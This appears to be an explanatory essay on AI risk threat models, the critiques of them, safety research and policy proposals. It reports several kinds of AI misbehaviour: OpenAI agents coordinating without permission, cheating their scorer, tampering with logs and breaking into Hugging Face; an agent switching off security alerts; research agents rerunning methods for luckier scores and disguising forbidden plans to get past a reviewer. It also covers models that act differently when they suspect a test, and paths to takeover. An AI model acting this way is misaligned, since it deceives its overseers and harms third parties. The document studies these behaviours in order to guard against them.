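Output can quickly outgrow review. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 changes a week, and staff and AI together produce 800. If output doubles every four months and nobody hires more reviewers, then after a year staff and AI will produce 6,400 changes a week, and reviewers will be able to read fewer than one in six.

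In September 2026 Anthropic published figures relevant to the top row of the table. It estimated that Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. It also found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. These findings are compatible, because even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

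AI is taking over research quickly, but Anthropic's figures don't show the runaway acceleration that the later steps depend on. They are also weaker evidence than an outside audit would be, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Neither figure measures reviewing, so a more informative number would be the share of AI-written work that enters Anthropic's systems without anyone reading it.

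The Decoder, a technology news site, describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. Progress might stall, people might keep setting the direction while AI does more and more of the work, or AI systems might improve themselves in a full recursive loop. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path, where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. People can set the direction of that much work without being able to check it, so even this future could include several steps in the table.

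### Comparing lists of risks

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Societies would then face a rapid series of important decisions that are hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these "grand challenges," and their list includes AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, extreme concentration of power, and the permanent "lock-in" of one set of values. It also includes the treatment of digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, damage to people's ability to work out what is true, the handling of sudden abundance, and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

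Most of these risks would arise because technology would speed up and people wouldn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine history after 1925 running ten times faster. In their version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They also imagine technology advancing at its actual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments would then be in much the same position as Anthropic's code reviewers.

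Narayanan and Kapoor give a different list in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay: accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, and many harms that are serious but not catastrophic, such as job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They leave out military AI because much of it is secret and it needs its own analysis. This is a large omission for anyone mainly worried about a race between armies.

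Both lists include concentration of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that whoever controls superintelligence could take over a country or the world, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and governments to use more ordinary AI to increase the power they already have. All four want many parties to have access to advanced AI. When people with opposing forecasts name the same danger, a legislator may be able to act on it without deciding whose forecast is right.

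An entry on a list gives much less detail than a threat model. "Space governance", for example, only names a subject. Nobody can assess it as a risk until a writer explains who might seize what, how they would do it, and why other countries couldn't stop them. The AI takeover entry is more developed, mainly because people have argued about the steps of a takeover for longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who divides existential risks from AI into decisive and accumulative ones. A decisive risk involves an "overt AI takeover pathway", such as an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk involves a gradual build-up of AI-induced threats, including severe vulnerabilities and the erosion of political and economic structures.

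Decisive and accumulative risks need different threat models. A decisive risk can often be written as a chain of steps, as in the table on research automation, and blocking any step prevents the harm from happening in that way. An accumulative risk comes from problems that add up. A country might survive weak computer security, public distrust of the news, or a few companies controlling most of the economy, but if it had all three problems, it might not recover from a large cyberattack. Fixing one problem would help but would not make the country safe. The warning signs are also harder to act on, because conditions get slightly worse each year and there is no single event that makes the need to act obvious.

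Narayanan and Kapoor want attention to shift roughly toward accumulative risks. But they note that Kasirzadeh's account depends largely on attackers, whereas they worry about "the current path of capitalism". They also doubt that such harms would be existential.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. Three outside investigators wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

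OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate test environments, but the agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports that within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked.

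The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

Comparing this with a loss-of-control threat model helps show what it adds to the case for worrying about superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) summarises the usual model. In it, people fail to specify exactly what they want, so an AI system pursues something else. Like the paperclip maximizer, it gathers resources that would help with almost any goal, and it avoids shutdown. It improves itself until it is far more capable than people and successfully resists their attempts to correct it.

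| Step towards loss of control | Did the incident show it? |
|---|---|
| A system pursues something that nobody intended | Yes. Agents tried to fool the scoring program |
| It seeks things that are useful for almost any goal | Partly. Agents broke into another company's systems to help them score well |
| It resists correction | Partly. Agents tried to tamper with logs, but OpenAI was able to contain them |
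| It improves itself until it far surpasses people | No. The agents worked on cheating, and people had trained the models |
| People cannot regain control | No |

The steps that would turn a break-in into a catastrophe didn't occur, but the incident replaced some speculation with evidence, especially about cooperation between agents. The usual threat model describes a single system, and a developer might have hoped to keep many agents safe by separating them. Because that safeguard failed, a revised threat model should include a step where agents coordinate without permission.

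The Breakthrough Journal essayists see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. On their account, the agents had learned these tactics in training, which rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. The essayists compare such tests to test flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft until something breaks, and they object to extrapolating from the tests to commercial products.

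This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary chatbot. It is a weaker reply to the threat model, which doesn't require a system to want anything. A system that has learned to deceive its examiners because deception earned rewards can still do harm. The essayists' explanation also meets one of the conditions in the table on research automation, since a flaw got through training because nobody caught it. The incident also damaged somebody else's property, which most test flights do not.

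One of the investigators, writing a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. It follows fairly directly from what the agents did that the incident was a warning, but the claim that it might be the last needs another assumption, such as that more capable agents would hide their behaviour until it was too late.

Six days was not long enough to establish the causes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation of such an incident should cover, among other things, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, which training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. The answers would help to decide between the essayists and the investigator, because a fault in one training run is much easier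 to fix than a tendency that appears whenever developers reward agents for results.

### Would people step in before it was too late?

Some critics accept that each step is possible but expect people to stop the process partway through. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, made this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023). They argue that species have driven others to extinction by competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment, and that AI can't yet do any of these by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and buildings, so a superintelligent AI would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, where machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories. Building that economy would take a long time, and people could stop at every major stage.

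Richards and colleagues also treat checkpoints as "red flags" that would show when a hypothetical danger was becoming real. If governments began building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, for example, people should do everything they could to stop them, with or without superintelligence. A threat model serves nearly the same purpose. The researchers support some research on the danger, but they deny that it deserves the same priority as pandemics or nuclear war.

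Their point about dependence is a stronger argument against extinction than against loss of control. A superintelligence that needed people would have a reason to keep them alive, but it could still control them, as a farmer controls the cows he depends on.

Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the checkpoints argument from explicit premises and divide the checkpoints into those before superintelligence exists and those after. They think the later ones offer little protection. An AI that outperformed people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, hack into other systems, and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to switch it off. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of these actions is. But if the system exceeded people at nearly everything, it would be reckless to rely on stopping it after it had turned against them.

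Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, provided that people recognise they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate in not building it. Recognising the danger is difficult because new abilities sometimes appear in AI models without warning. As evidence about cooperation, they cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which no leading laboratory joined. (One co-author works for that institute.) However, OpenAI did pause some training after the incidents of 2026.

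Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked about a hypothetical AI that was exterminating people, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" In July 2026, people did notice an attack by OpenAI's agents, but the victim disclosed it four days before OpenAI traced it to them. A checkpoint protects people only if someone is watching for the warning sign and has the authority to act on it.

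Having many checkpoints also helps less than it seems to. If people had five opportunities to stop a disaster and a 50% chance of taking each one, they would miss all five only about 3% of the time, assuming each miss was independent of the others. But a company that skips one safety check because a rival is close behind will probably skip the others for the same reason.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the objection, ordinary business caution would catch an unsafe system while it was still doing minor tasks. Self-driving cars are their best evidence. Waymo, which they describe as the most cautious of four companies, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit.

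The AI Futures Project disputes the related claim that safety worries will slow the adoption of AI, and offers Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, as a counterexample. After X released an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent sexual threats for hours. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The AI Futures Project concludes that the least cautious users and companies will set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious ones, such as hospitals and courts.

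Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody had put Grok in charge of anything important, so it had failed the kind of minor test they have in mind. But the failure had few consequences for Grok. At about the same time, the American Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including Grok's maker. Narayanan and Kapoor set military uses aside in their essay, so they can't use it to explain why early failures would keep unsafe AI out of an army.

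For a system to fail early, its tests must also resemble the job it will do. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. They use the example to show why cautious institutions adopt AI slowly, but it also shows that an unsafe system can pass its early tests and reach patients.

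The self-driving companies suffered for their failures because anyone can see a crash and tell which company's car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. An error that an AI system introduced into another company's research would probably be more like the harms of social media, because it might take months to find and longer to trace to its source.

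### Why detailed scenarios are easy to pick apart

Critics of a vague warning ask for a detailed scenario, then often dismiss it as far-fetched when they get one. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who takes the danger seriously, thinks neither side is simply being unreasonable. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it harder to convince critics.

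A truly convincing account of how to cause a catastrophe would help someone cause it, so responsible writers leave out steps, and critics then complain that the steps are missing. A strong enough argument also leads people to prevent the disaster, after which the danger may seem never to have been real. Some people remember the year-2000 problem as a false alarm and forget how many programs engineers had to repair.

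The last paradox applies particularly to superintelligence. If a human writer can describe a plan in detail, the plan doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so it can't show what a superintelligence would add. Similarly, a chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will beat him without being able to predict the moves. But he has good evidence for his prediction because grandmasters have beaten a great many beginners, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

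Nielsen notes that these obstacles exist whether or not the danger is real. They explain why a good argument might be missing, but they are not a reason to assume that one exists.

In *ASI existential risk* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Nielsen (2025) works through a scenario as a series of objections and replies. A writer can do the same with research automation. The writer claims that a flaw will slip past the reviewers, and a critic answers that the company would hire more of them. The writer replies that there aren't enough qualified people, so the critic suggests using AI to review the code. The writer points out that an AI reviewer might have the same flaw, and the critic proposes a reviewer from another company. Each reply makes the scenario more specific and gives the critic something new to doubt.

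The critic also has a good chance of finding an error in a detailed scenario. If a scenario has ten independent details, each 90% likely to be right, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten are. But an error is weak evidence against the danger, because the same harm might come about in a slightly different way. Even if the doctor typed the right number, the hospital's patient could still receive an overdose because a nurse misread a label.

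Nielsen complains that many sceptics engage with such scenarios only defensively, "looking for minor holes that can justify dismissal". He also criticises his own side's writing, which he finds full of overconfident claims and sometimes outright holes. He traces much of the disagreement to how far people trust toy models, deliberately simplified pictures of how something works. In the early twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström disagreed about whether human activity could change the climate because they trusted different toy models. Scientists took decades to build satisfactory ones. The comparison supports taking an early warning seriously, but it equally supports developing better models, since two excellent scientists reached opposite conclusions from poor ones.

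Some objections to a threat model matter much more than others. In the research example, showing that people can review AI's work as fast as it arrives would remove a condition the whole pathway needs, whereas the flaw could still come from somewhere else if a critic ruled out a faulty scoring rule. Defenders who answer every refuted pathway with a new one can never lose the argument, and they give a legislator nothing to check. It would be fairer for defenders to say in advance which finding would make them give up the threat model, such as several years in which AI did most of the research and independent auditors kept finding that people had caught the errors the auditors had planted.

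## Choosing safety research and checking that it works

A threat model identifies points where people could intervene, but researchers still have to find interventions that work. Researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to replace general worry about AI with problems that people could start on immediately. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), lists five ways a machine-learning system could cause an accident and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Researchers are still working on all five problems.

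| Problem | How the cleaning robot might fail | A recent version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean | A user bans Slack messages, and an agent switches off security alerts too |
| Reward hacking | It earns rewards for seeing no mess, so it disables its vision | Agents try to fool the program that scores them |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check every object, so it throws out somebody's phone | AI writes more code than people can review |
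| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | A model reaches outside systems during an internal test |
| Distributional shift | It cleans a factory as if it were an office | A model behaves differently in tests and in real use |

Amodei and colleagues saw no need to bring in superintelligence. They thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and they expected the five problems to matter more as AI improved. Their list names the specific problems critics ask for, but it doesn't show that solving them would make a superintelligence safe.

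Naming a problem did let people propose solutions and find the faults in them. A designer could take points away from the robot for breaking a vase, but nobody can list everything it shouldn't break. Penalising every change to the room would avoid the need for a list, but the robot might then stop other people from changing anything. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, though this fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box when it stops. Amodei and colleagues didn't solve the problem, but each failed attempt gave the next researcher a specific fault to fix.

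The Slack example comes from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). An AI agent at OpenAI interpreted a user's ban on Slack messages as covering monitoring alerts, so it disabled them.

Reward hacking now varies widely between models. The safety company Gray Swan tested for it in 25 scenarios and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A capable model evidently doesn't have to cheat often, at least in tests.

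Scalable oversight has become a harder problem since 2016, when Amodei and colleagues worried that checking a robot's work would take too much of people's time. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term for aligning models smarter than people, whose work people might not be able to judge however much time they had.

### Pairing risks with research

The 2016 list covers accidents, so it leaves out people who use AI to do harm on purpose. Google DeepMind's research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is broader and names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

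DeepMind's researchers propose preventing misuse by finding out early whether a model has dangerous abilities, and then keeping those abilities from attackers. They would do this by protecting the model from theft, restricting who can use it, monitoring how people use it and building safeguards into the model.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build a model with the right aims, through more robust training and "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI's work. The second is to limit the harm if the first fails, for instance by monitoring the model and restricting what it can access.

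Pairing risks with research like this lets a funder ask which step of which threat model a project would block. Amplified oversight, for example, is relevant to the risk that AI will produce research faster than people can review it. The pairing also exposes gaps. The agenda concentrates on misuse and misalignment, so it offers much less to someone who fears that several smaller problems will gradually weaken a country.

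Work on one risk can also make another worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Unless something prevents it, a model that follows its users' wishes more faithfully will also do so for a user who wants a weapon. The two authors think alignment needn't have this effect in principle, and they recommend pairing it with work on robustness and good governance. A funder should therefore ask how a project affects the risks of both misalignment and misuse.

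### Training models not to act covertly

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses "scheming" to mean that a model secretly pursues its own agenda, which is close to deceptive alignment. A secret agenda is hard to observe, so OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, measured a narrower behavior called "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI led most of the training and Apollo led the evaluations.

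Punishing a model whenever it deceives someone may only teach it to hide the deception better. OpenAI compares such a model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks, so that he looks as lawful as an honest trader and more successful. The researchers therefore trained two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short set of principles before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and tell the model to report any that occur. If the model can't comply, it should refuse to act and say so openly. The researchers hoped that a model reasoning from principles would also behave well in situations its training hadn't covered.

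They tested the models in more than 180 new environments, which other researchers had built using different methods. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but a few serious failures remained.

OpenAI also measured deception in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, where a model might, for instance, claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because OpenAI measured them differently, but the smaller drop is a good reason not to expect a thirtyfold improvement in everyday use.

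The training also made the models more aware that they were being tested. To find out whether this affected their behavior, the researchers edited the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such thoughts made them less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they suspected a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, describes a similar result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When researchers suppressed some of the model's internal signals for fake or suspicious content, it mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

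Tests can also make models look less safe than they are, as OpenAI later found in one kind of test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. In a test of whether agents respect warnings, the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports.

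The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When a model guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took a genuine warning for a planted one. Hsu and Arnesen then tried telling models about the test. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose changed the results greatly, in opposite directions. They matched tests to real cases only approximately, and their sample of six models was small.

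At least one newer model seems to respond to a smaller hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment, which they call very tentative, that added a line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line reveals some of the test's purpose as well as its existence, so this result is compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found.

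Researchers also can't be sure how often models recognise tests. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may do so more consistently than researchers believe.

Tests are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. But a funder shouldn't read a figure such as 0.4% as the rate at which a model will misbehave once people are using it.

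### Using AI to find the fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do most of the research. The agents worked on ten failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Some of these already cause harm, while others, such as power seeking, appear in threat models for superintelligence.

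For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote down a method before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored each trained model, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again.

A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model got 40% on a benchmark before training and 70% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores for each failure with a geometric mean, which penalises a method for neglecting any one benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give.

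To check that the agents hadn't just learned to get high scores from the scoring program, Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden for each failure. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. They usually helped in open-ended audits too, where another AI invented new situations to provoke the failure.

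Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. But their samples were so small that a method would usually fail this check only if it lowered scores by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions dropped in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

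For comparison, they paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours developing ideas. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the AI closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%.

The comparison isn't fair, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as fair. The human researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents could try repeatedly. The AI result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed. If 150 people each toss a coin ten times, one of them will probably get at least nine heads by chance. The study is better evidence that AI can search cheaply through many methods, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour that the human researchers received.

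The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had run the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. Others disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

All of this depends on benchmarks, so people must know about a failure and be able to score it before an agent can work on it. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark. Their method is therefore most helpful for dangers that people have already named.

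### Making the whole argument

To decide whether to release a model, people have to combine many results and say what follows from them. A single result, such as a low rate of covert actions in one study, isn't enough. A safety case sets out this reasoning in writing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries such as nuclear power.

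In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. Events the month before show why a company might need one that early. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal hacking tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards.

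Suppose a company in that position wants to resume training. In its safety case, the company might claim that the model won't harm anyone outside the company during training. To support this, it could argue that the model has no route to the internet, that staff would notice if the model found one, and that they could stop the run before it did any damage. Each claim needs its own evidence. For the first, the company might report that professional hackers spent a month looking for a route and found none. For the last, it might describe a drill in which staff stopped a run within two minutes.

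Critics can then attack a particular claim instead of the company's general attitude to safety. They might object that the hackers were less skilled than the model will be by the end of training, or that the drill took place on a weekday afternoon when everyone was at work. The company then has to answer the objection or change its plans. If two claims rest on the same evidence, such as a single monitoring program, a critic can point out that both would fail together.

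A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The company has to rely on evidence from earlier models, or on safeguards that would work no matter how the new model behaves.

Evidence from earlier models can also be wrong. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will break the rules to finish. A safety case based on the older audits might have been logical and still reached the wrong conclusion. Safety cases therefore need reviewers who can reject them, preferably people who don't work for the developer.

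### How outside reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six categories, one of which, existential safety, covers their plans for highly advanced AI. In the newest edition, from July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ in this category and Google DeepMind a D. The other six companies, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received an F, according to the institute's summary. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

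Seven reviewers set the grades. Five are AI researchers: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng. The others are Robert Trager, who studies international governance, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. All seven read public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and the institute averaged their grades without revealing who gave which grade.

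The reviewers gave the companies some credit, such as for Meta's provisions on loss of control, but found their efforts "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the industry's reliance on inspecting models' internals and reading their written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". In their experiment, OpenAI and Apollo did try to prevent covert actions, but they depended on reading the models' reasoning to check whether the training had worked.

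These grades are expert judgements, not measurements of risk. The institute campaigns for tighter controls on AI, and some of the reviewers had taken public positions before the grading. Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A panel that doubts superintelligence is possible might think no plan was needed.

Companies that don't answer the survey are also difficult to grade. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). However, Meta and Z.ai did answer and still got an F. The index also covers only evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, so it doesn't reflect anything the companies have changed since then.

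Despite these reservations, the index is useful for judging proposals that rely on developers to prepare on their own. Readers can easily check some of the reviewers' complaints, such as that several companies have published no safety framework, without sharing the panel's views about extinction.

### Does success on present models carry over?

Researchers can experiment only on the models they have, so people who fund this work partly because they fear superintelligence are betting that the results will hold for far more capable systems.

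The ten-failure study offers some support for that bet. Its methods worked on larger models, and Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the finished Opus 4.8 scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally capable, with ratings of 156 and 158 on a common index, so the result provides little evidence about a system that outperforms everyone who trains it.

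Research on how training spreads from one kind of behaviour to others offers another reason for hope. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model started behaving badly in general, and advised a bored user to take random expired medicines. Some safety researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought this might be very good news, because a few good lessons might likewise make a model behave well in general, including in situations nobody thought to train it for.

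A later experiment at Anthropic suggests the opposite. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, which rewarded cheating, and it learned to cheat whenever it expected a grade. In ordinary conversation it still refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it would help if the researchers made the request look like a graded task. The bad behavior had spread only to situations similar to the training tasks. If good behavior is equally limited, a model could behave well in situations like those in its training and unpredictably elsewhere, and a superintelligence would probably meet many situations that no trainer had imagined.

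Pessimists can also point to OpenAI's observation that many faults fade as models improve, but scheming becomes more dangerous because a more capable model would be better at it. Newer models are also better at spotting artificial tests, so evidence from these tests may become less reliable just as people need it most.

Both experiments also depended on people's ability to recognise failures. Chen and colleagues needed benchmarks with answers that people trusted, and the anti-scheming study needed reasoning that people could read. These conditions may not hold for a system whose work is too advanced for its examiners to judge.

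Learning from mistakes may also stop working with superintelligence. OpenAI built new tests from real incidents with its long-running agents and found that improving the agents' results on those tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is some of the best evidence that safety research helps outside the laboratory. But this method requires incidents that people survive and can study, and they might not get a second attempt if a superintelligence escaped control.

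Research on present models is still worth doing. OpenAI's stated reason for studying models that recognise tests is to understand how the behaviour arises before it has more serious consequences. An explanation can remain useful after a particular fix stops working. Present models also cause harm, so a method that makes them less deceptive is worth having even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

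A funder can ask researchers to predict, before a developer trains its next model, how well their method will work on it. If a method that cut deception by 80% in one generation cuts it by only 20% in the next, the funder learns that the method probably won't last. A run of correct predictions would justify more confidence in predictions about the following generation, but much less in predictions about a system that can outthink the people testing it.

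## Judging policy proposals that leave their measures open

A funder can ask researchers to predict their results and stop paying if the predictions fail. Legislators and voters have a harder job because campaigners often ask them to support an aim before anyone has worked out the measures. The best-known example in AI is a one-sentence statement that tens of thousands of people have signed.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

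The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. It would last until a broad consensus of scientists held that developers would proceed safely and keep the system under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. A note above the statement gives the usual definition of superintelligence and lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security risks and human extinction.

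The Statement lists several harms but none of the steps that lead to them. Its only word for the mitigation is "prohibition", which leaves open who would enforce the rule and which experiments it would cover. The two conditions limit how long the prohibition lasts, but nobody has said who would judge whether they hold. A broad consensus might mean 60% of AI researchers or 95%, and the public might accept superintelligence in one country and reject it in another.

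The institute launched the Statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By late July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI also signed, according to *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, received an F for its plans for highly advanced AI in the institute's own safety index, so signing evidently doesn't commit anyone to a particular measure.

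*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) reports a national poll that the institute released with the Statement. In it, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, often says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to get that figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%, which includes everyone who was undecided or wanted something milder than the Statement. The 64% is the better measure of support for the Statement.

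Even signatories disagree about what the statement means. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes it to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He places it between two open letters from 2023. One was the institute's call for a six-month pause, a specific measure. The other asked only that the world make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

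The signatories' reasons also differ. Tegmark says Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon and others feared that workers would end up living on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. This breadth is good evidence of political support but much weaker evidence that the signatories agree on what the danger is. The coalition could split when someone drafts a law, because a ban meant to protect jobs would cover many systems that could never take over a country.

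### Ball's objection

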